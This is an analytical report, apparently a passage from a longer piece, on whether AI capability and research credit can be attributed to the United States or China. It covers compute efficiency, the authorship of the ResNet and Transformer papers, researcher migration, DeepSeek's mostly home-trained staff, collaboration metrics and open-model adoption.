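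DeepSeek's last place, which contrasts with its reputation for efficiency, depends on which models one counts. In a separate regression on the 61 larger models from major developers, DeepSeek is level with Google and about seven times as efficient as Meta. The figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too uncertain in either analysis to rank those companies against the Chinese ones. The data predate K3 and GLM-5.3, but in the period they cover, a developer's country predicted little about its efficiency.

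### Rankings inside each country

Lambert's July ranking, which put Moonshot and Z.ai above Meta and Google, didn't last. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third, Moonshot fifth, Z.ai sixth and Google seventh. On 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place.

Part of Google's rise may come from a change in the index, since the company that runs it had introduced a new version the day before. Even so, a large lab can fall behind for some months because of a poor model or slow releases and then recover. Compute seems to limit how far a lab can get over a few years, but over a few months its progress also depends a good deal on its choices.

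Rates of improvement don't split by country either. On Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that the Chinese labs Z.ai and Moonshot were gaining 16 and 14 points a year, about as fast as OpenAI at 14. Anthropic, also American, was the outlier at 25, though its figure falls to 18 without Mythos Preview, whose score was itself an estimate.

### Labs outside both countries

France is a useful comparison because export controls do not stop its companies from buying Nvidia's best chips. Its leading lab, Mistral, was still well behind. Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4 scored 26 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports 57 for OpenAI's model. Mistral's score is only slightly above the median of 23 for large open-weight models. Legal access to chips is evidently not enough without the money to buy them in large numbers. scaling01 thinks Europe has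 the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing.

In Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis names France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the notable contributors outside the two leading countries. The Swiss model Apertus and the Emirati model K2-V2 share the top score on Artificial Analysis's Openness Index with the Allen Institute's Olmo.

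When a country has only one prominent lab, the effect of the country can't be separated from the effect of the lab. Mistral's results, for example, can't show whether French labs in general would do well with more compute. Another problem is that DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. It was founded and is based in London, and much of its staff works in Britain, but its compute comes from its American owner, Google.

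### Data for a proper test

A proper test would estimate an equation such as

capability = a + b × log(compute) + c × country + d × openness + date effect + remainder,

where *c* is the advantage of one country over another at equal compute. Researchers would need each lab's total compute, including experiments, with the type of chip and the number of hours. They would also need scores on private tests, and the date on which training ended, since labs hold finished models back for different lengths of time. Company listings have been the best source so far, and Denain and Wu hoped for more from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic.

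More disclosure by OpenAI would have limited value, because no Chinese lab is known to have comparable compute. Any estimate of what a Chinese lab of that size would achieve would be an extrapolation. The most informative comparisons are between labs with less compute, such as Moonshot and Z.ai against Thinking Machines. Lambert judged Thinking Machines' first model strong but not in the class of Moonshot's K3. That would count in Moonshot's favour if the two labs had similar compute, but nobody outside them knows whether they do.

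The number of models also limits the comparison. If the 41-fold spread in efficiency within companies holds in both countries and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, researchers would need about 70 independent models from each country for an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference between the countries. Variants of the same base model don't count as independent, and differences between companies would raise the number needed.

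A sudden change in chip supply would avoid some of these problems, because researchers could compare the same labs before and after. Suppose looser controls cut Z.ai's 18-fold gap to ninefold. By the formula above, its lag should fall from 8–11 months to about 6–8 months. A much larger drop would mean the lab was using its chips better than the leaders do, while almost no drop would mean something other than chips was holding it back.

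## Why an advance is hard to credit to one country

Comparisons of American and Chinese AI assign every paper, model and researcher to a country, but analysts do this by different rules. They may use the authors' country of birth, their education, their employer's headquarters, the place where they worked, the source of the money, or the origin of the earlier work they built on. All six rules lead to the same country for many papers, but to different countries for two of the most influential papers in modern AI.

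### The residual network

In December 2015 Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun of Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, which introduced the residual network, or ResNet. Extra layers should let a network learn more, but beyond a certain depth the networks of the time got worse, even on the data they trained on. In one of the paper's experiments, a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20. The team's solution was to have each block of layers compute a change to its input instead of a complete new output:

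output = x + F(x),

where *x* is the input and *F* is what the block computes. A block with nothing useful to add can keep F(x) near zero and pass *x* on unchanged. The team trained a network with 152 layers this way and won that year's ImageNet competition, the main contest in image recognition. The Transformer uses the same addition around each of its attention and feed-forward layers, and its inventors cite the ResNet paper for it.

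The ResNet paper had four authors, all of whom were born and took their first degrees in China. Kaiming He had a doctorate from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, and Jian Sun had one from Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xiangyu Zhang and Shaoqing Ren were doctoral students at Chinese universities and interns at Microsoft. The work was done in China, but Microsoft, which funded it, has its headquarters in the United States. The paper gives the authors' affiliation only as "Microsoft Research", so a database could easily file it under the United States.

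The ResNet team modelled its basic network on one from Oxford, used a normalisation method from Google, and tested it on an image collection started by researchers at Princeton. Seven months before the ResNet paper, three researchers at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA had published highway networks, which also carry a layer's input forward, but through a gate that the network learns to open and close. The ResNet team called this work concurrent, but Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the three, regards ResNet as a highway network with its gates always open. Even assigning credit by ideas alone therefore requires judging who influenced whom.

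### The authors of the Transformer

The Transformer paper has eight authors from six countries. Two of them, Noam Shazeer and Jakob Uszkoreit, were born in the United States, but Uszkoreit had German parents and studied in Berlin. The table applies each rule to both papers.

| Rule | ResNet (2015) | Transformer (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Country of birth | China 4 | United States 2, India 2, Britain, Canada, Poland and Ukraine 1 each |
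| First degree | China 4 | India 2, United States, Germany, Britain, Canada, Poland and Ukraine 1 each |
| Latest place of study | Mainland China 3, Hong Kong 1 | United States 3, Germany 2, Britain, Canada and Ukraine 1 each |
| Employer's headquarters | United States | United States |
| Place of work | China | United States |
| Funding | United States | United States |
| Earlier work | Britain, United States, Switzerland | Canada, Germany, China, Britain and others |

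The Transformer built on an attention mechanism from researchers in Montreal and Bremen, a normalisation method from Toronto, a method from Edinburgh for splitting words into smaller units, and ResNet from Beijing. It is usually described as an American invention, which is correct by headquarters, place of work and funding, but only one of its eight authors earned a first degree in the United States.

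Analysts also have to decide how to divide a paper between countries. The Transformer paper lists one of its eight authors, Aidan Gomez, at the University of Toronto, although a footnote says he did the work at Google. Whole counting gives every country on a paper one full credit, so the United States and Canada each get one. Fractional counting divides a single credit among the authors, so the United States gets 7/8 and Canada 1/8.

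Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses whole counting, which gives each country or territory full credit for every paper with an author there. The ten leading countries and territories received 155 credits for the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 because many of the papers had authors in more than one place.

The rules are useful for different purposes. The employer's headquarters shows which country's company controls a result and profits from it. The place of work shows which government can regulate it and where colleagues will pick up the unwritten know-how. Where the researchers studied shows which universities can produce such researchers.

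None of the rules shows who benefits later. Sun and Zhang went from Microsoft to Megvii, a Chinese company now under American sanctions, while Kaiming He went to Facebook and later to MIT. Two of the researchers who introduced the Transformer helped found AI companies in Toronto and Tokyo.

### Chinese researchers at American institutions

At the level of a whole field, a change of rule can reverse the ranking of countries. The Paulson Institute, an American think tank, took a random 175 of the 1,428 papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the leading meetings in AI, and traced all 675 authors. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough stand-in for origin. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, report these figures alongside those from a second sample in 2022:

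| Share of NeurIPS authors | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, by first degree | 29% | 20% |
| 2019, by institution | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, by first degree | Nearly half | Not reported |
| 2022, by institution | 28% | 42% |

In 2019 more authors had a first degree from China than from any other country, but American institutions had more than five times as many authors as Chinese institutions. This is because 56% of the authors with a Chinese first degree studied or worked at American institutions and only 37% at Chinese ones. Of all authors at American institutions, 31% had an American first degree and 27% had a Chinese one.

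Sheehan and Zhuang then looked up the 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 sample who had been at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or doing postdocs. More than half of those in companies worked for seven large firms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

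With a sample of 100, the true rate of staying could plausibly be between about 80% and 94%. The study also classifies institutions by headquarters, so someone who had moved to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would count as staying at an American institution, and fewer than 87 may have stayed in the United States itself.

The sample covers only people who had arrived by 2019. But more recent data reported by Stanford HAI show that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Slightly more people still arrive than leave. The company that collected the data does not track AI talent in China, so the data can't show how many Chinese researchers have stopped coming.

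American labs would take a long time to empty if fewer researchers arrived. If 13 of every 100 researchers leave over six years, about 2.3% leave each year, and half of the original group would remain after 30 years, ignoring retirement. The effect would appear sooner among young researchers, who do much of the work on new models.

Counting people equally can also hide what matters most. One of the ten who left for China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in Beijing in 2023. Yang had graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and earned a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. During those years, Yang worked with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Google to develop XLNet, a language model published in 2019.

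Yang is from China and works for a Chinese company, but earned a doctorate in the United States. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has mixed origins, because its linear attention extends a method from MIT and Nvidia. Yang's departure from the United States gave China one of its strongest labs, but it counts for one percentage point in the Carnegie figures. Of the other nine returnees, one also founded a start-up, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

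### DeepSeek's home-trained staff

DeepSeek is the best evidence that China can reach the frontier without sending its researchers abroad. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, examined the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They took each person's past affiliations from OpenAlex, a free database of scientific papers, and found them for 201:

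- 111, or 55%, had only ever had affiliations in China;
- 197, or 98%, had had at least one Chinese affiliation;
- 49, or 24%, had had an American affiliation at some point, and 31 of these for only one year.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution extended the study to seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Most of the 80 with American experience are now in China.

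These figures are less reliable than they look because the database identifies people by the names on their papers, and many Chinese researchers share the same name in Latin letters. It has probably merged some of DeepSeek's staff with other people of the same name. The study's list of American affiliations includes Pfizer, a cancer centre, a fuel-cell company and Boston Children's Hospital, which are unlikely places to find people who build language models. The study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, whereas published biographies place Liang's education and career in China.

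Such errors would mostly add foreign affiliations that the researchers never had, so the true share of home-trained staff may be higher than 55%. It could also be lower, because the database would not show that someone had studied abroad if they published nothing there.

Missing data matter more in the update because 85 of the 356 people have no known affiliation. The home-trained share would be 41% if none of them trained only in China and 65% if all of them did. The higher figure is more likely, because the first study found that people without records tended to have published little, which suggests they were junior staff.

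Foreign experience is more common among the 31 people the update identifies as having worked on all seven papers. Only ten of them had been exclusively at Chinese institutions. People with experience abroad therefore seem to have had a disproportionately large part in DeepSeek's work, though mistaken matches could affect this group too.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and investment in computing cannot by themselves preserve an American lead, because China now trains its own frontier researchers. There is good evidence that China trains such researchers, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek's ideas came from China. Researchers who have never left China can still read Google's papers, and DeepSeek's papers cite American work on mixture-of-experts layers, reinforcement learning and multi-token prediction.

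### Joint papers and citations

Studies of joint papers seem to contradict one another because they measure different things. Stanford HAI found that American and Chinese researchers wrote 9,660 AI papers together in 2021, five times as many as in 2010. American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560. According to *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025), China was still the strongest partner of American, British and EU researchers in AI in data up to 2024.

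Other studies find a decline in collaboration between the United States and China. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers from 2000 to 2025 and describe the years since 2022 as a period of "strategic bifurcation", in which one network forms around each country. Marina Zhang, who led the study, told The Wire China that the partnership had peaked in 2019. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* finds the same peak across 74 technologies, not only AI. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and in slightly more than a quarter by the time of that analysis.

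Much of the disagreement disappears after adjusting for the growth of research. ASPI defines collaboration intensity as

intensity = joint papers / √(papers by country A × papers by country B).

Suppose two countries each publish 1,000 papers and write 100 together, which gives a collaboration intensity of 0.1. If each later publishes 2,000 and they write 150 together, their joint work has grown by half, but the intensity has fallen to 0.075. ASPI gives more weight to joint papers with authors from fewer other countries. By its measure, American–Chinese collaboration is returning toward its 2005 level.

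Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, use a different correction on nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They build random networks in which each country keeps roughly its actual number of partners and joint papers, then compare the real links with the random ones:

score = (observed links − expected links) / standard deviation.

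The correction matters because raw counts favour large countries. In 2021 researchers in France wrote 198 papers with colleagues in Italy and 52 with colleagues in Tunisia, but papers with France made up almost 15% of Tunisia's joint papers and about 5% of Italy's.

By this measure, the United States and China have worked together less than expected since 2000, and the shortfall became more significant over time even though the number of joint papers rose. Citations between the two countries show the same pattern. The data end in 2021, before DeepSeek and Moonshot published their influential papers.

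Political rivalry explains only part of the divergence. It began long before 2018, when the American government launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that mainly prosecuted academics. Gallo and colleagues also find that most of the countries producing the most AI research are moving apart, including the leading ones in Europe. Researchers in a large and growing community can find more of their collaborators at home, whatever their governments do.

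The citation result is also weak evidence about the frontier, because the study counts every AI paper equally and few of them concern large language models. The labs that train the largest models still adopt techniques published by their counterparts across the Pacific, often within a year or so.

### Whose open models researchers build on

Researchers also depend on other countries when they download a foreign model and train it further. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones.

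The shift is larger among derivatives, the models that people make by adapting existing ones. The Chinese share rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. Europe's fell from 58% in January 2024, when Mistral's first models were popular, to 4%. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models produced 72.7% of the text from leading open models in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier.

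Most of this comes from one company, Alibaba, whose Qwen models had 942 million downloads, or 82% of the Chinese total, and 69% of all new derivatives. Without Qwen, Chinese models would have about 208 million downloads, far fewer than American models. Excluding Meta's Llama as well, which had 476 million, reduces the American total to 247 million, close to China's. OpenRouter's figures are more evenly spread, with DeepSeek at 31.1% and the phone maker Xiaomi at 27.2%, so China's lead there doesn't depend on Alibaba.

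Downloads are a rough measure of influence. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads. To compare models of similar size and age, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11.0 after two. DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1. China leads in total adoption, but some of the most popular large models for their size are American.

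Lambert and Brand assign models by the location of the developer's headquarters, which they call an "imperfect proxy". They list the Israeli company AI21 Labs under the United States, and Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York, under Europe. These choices barely affect the totals. Models built in one country on weights from another are harder to assign. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made one of its distilled R1 models by training Llama, from the American company Meta, on R1's outputs. Cursor built Composer 2 in the United States on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

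*The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports an analysis of conference papers that found the Chinese model Qwen in 63 papers with authors from American organisations. A count of joint authors would miss any of those papers that no Chinese researcher had worked on. The article also quotes Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who studies Chinese AI, describing the two countries' AI ecosystems as "inextricably enmeshed".

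### How far the two countries are separating

The strongest case for growing separation concerns people and institutions. On 23 March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS published a rule that appeared to bar anyone from an institution under American sanctions. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that the organisers withdrew the rule four days later, apologised and said they had meant to exclude only people on a narrower list of drug traffickers and terrorists.

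By then the China Association for Science and Technology, a large official body, had ended its funding for scholars to attend the 2026 conference (*Statement*, 2026). It also said that papers accepted there would no longer count as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. Chinese scholarly societies could still recognise such papers after their own review, so it was not a complete boycott. Nevertheless, one Chinese scientist who had helped oversee the conference's reviewing in the past told The Wire China that many peers had decided not to submit papers, because they feared this would look politically incorrect in China and harm their careers. Another researcher, at a Chinese university, was still undecided.

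American researchers described similar caution. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university said it had become very hard to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. These are individual impressions, but they fit the fall in collaboration since 2019 and the high share of DeepSeek staff trained in China.

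Gallo and colleagues find that Britain and Germany have moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan have done the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both, so ideas can pass between the United States and China through these countries even if direct ties weaken.

AI technology could diverge between countries that use different chips. Code that runs fast on Nvidia's chips usually needs rewriting for Huawei's, and methods designed around one chip may bring smaller efficiency gains on another. Nvidia still supplies over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, while Huawei's share is small but growing. If China shifted to Huawei's chips, code would be harder to reuse across borders. The shift would hinder the spread of ideas less, because engineers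 can adapt them to different chips, as they have done with linear attention on Google's.

Publication has so far kept ideas moving between American and Chinese labs even though their researchers have less personal contact. An engineer at DeepSeek who trained in China can learn a method from a Google paper without having American colleagues, but would find it much harder to learn one that circulates only among friends in San Francisco. If labs in both countries stopped publishing, the loss of personal contact would matter far more, and it would become more accurate to describe an advance as American or Chinese.

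### Claims that survive a change of rule

The most robust claim is that China's share of AI research is growing. Its share at NeurIPS rose between 2019 and 2022, whether authors are counted by the country of their first degree or of their institution. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers, the number credited to China rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the number credited to the United States fell from 64 to 46. According to The Wire China, Chinese institutions overtook American ones in NeurIPS papers in 2025, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor.

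The claim that China already leads in research is weaker. In 2024 China published the most AI papers and received 20.6% of citations, compared with 12.6% for the United States, but the United States had more of the 100 most-cited papers. The contrast between measures is sharper for patents. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents received 52% of all citations from later patents between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese patents 30%. Inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, so these citation shares are an imperfect measure of importance.

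American organisations lead in producing major models when models are credited by the researchers' employer and place of work. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable American models in 2025 and 30 Chinese ones. This count doesn't show a similar lead for people born or educated in the United States. In the 2019 NeurIPS sample, more than two thirds of the researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in another country.

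Apart from small exceptions for staff who studied abroad, DeepSeek's models are Chinese by every rule except the one about earlier work. By that rule, almost no modern language model belongs wholly to one country, because nearly all of them use the Transformer, which uses ResNet's residual connections. The rule is therefore no help in ranking countries, but it is the most useful one for judging what a country would lose if labs elsewhere stopped publishing.
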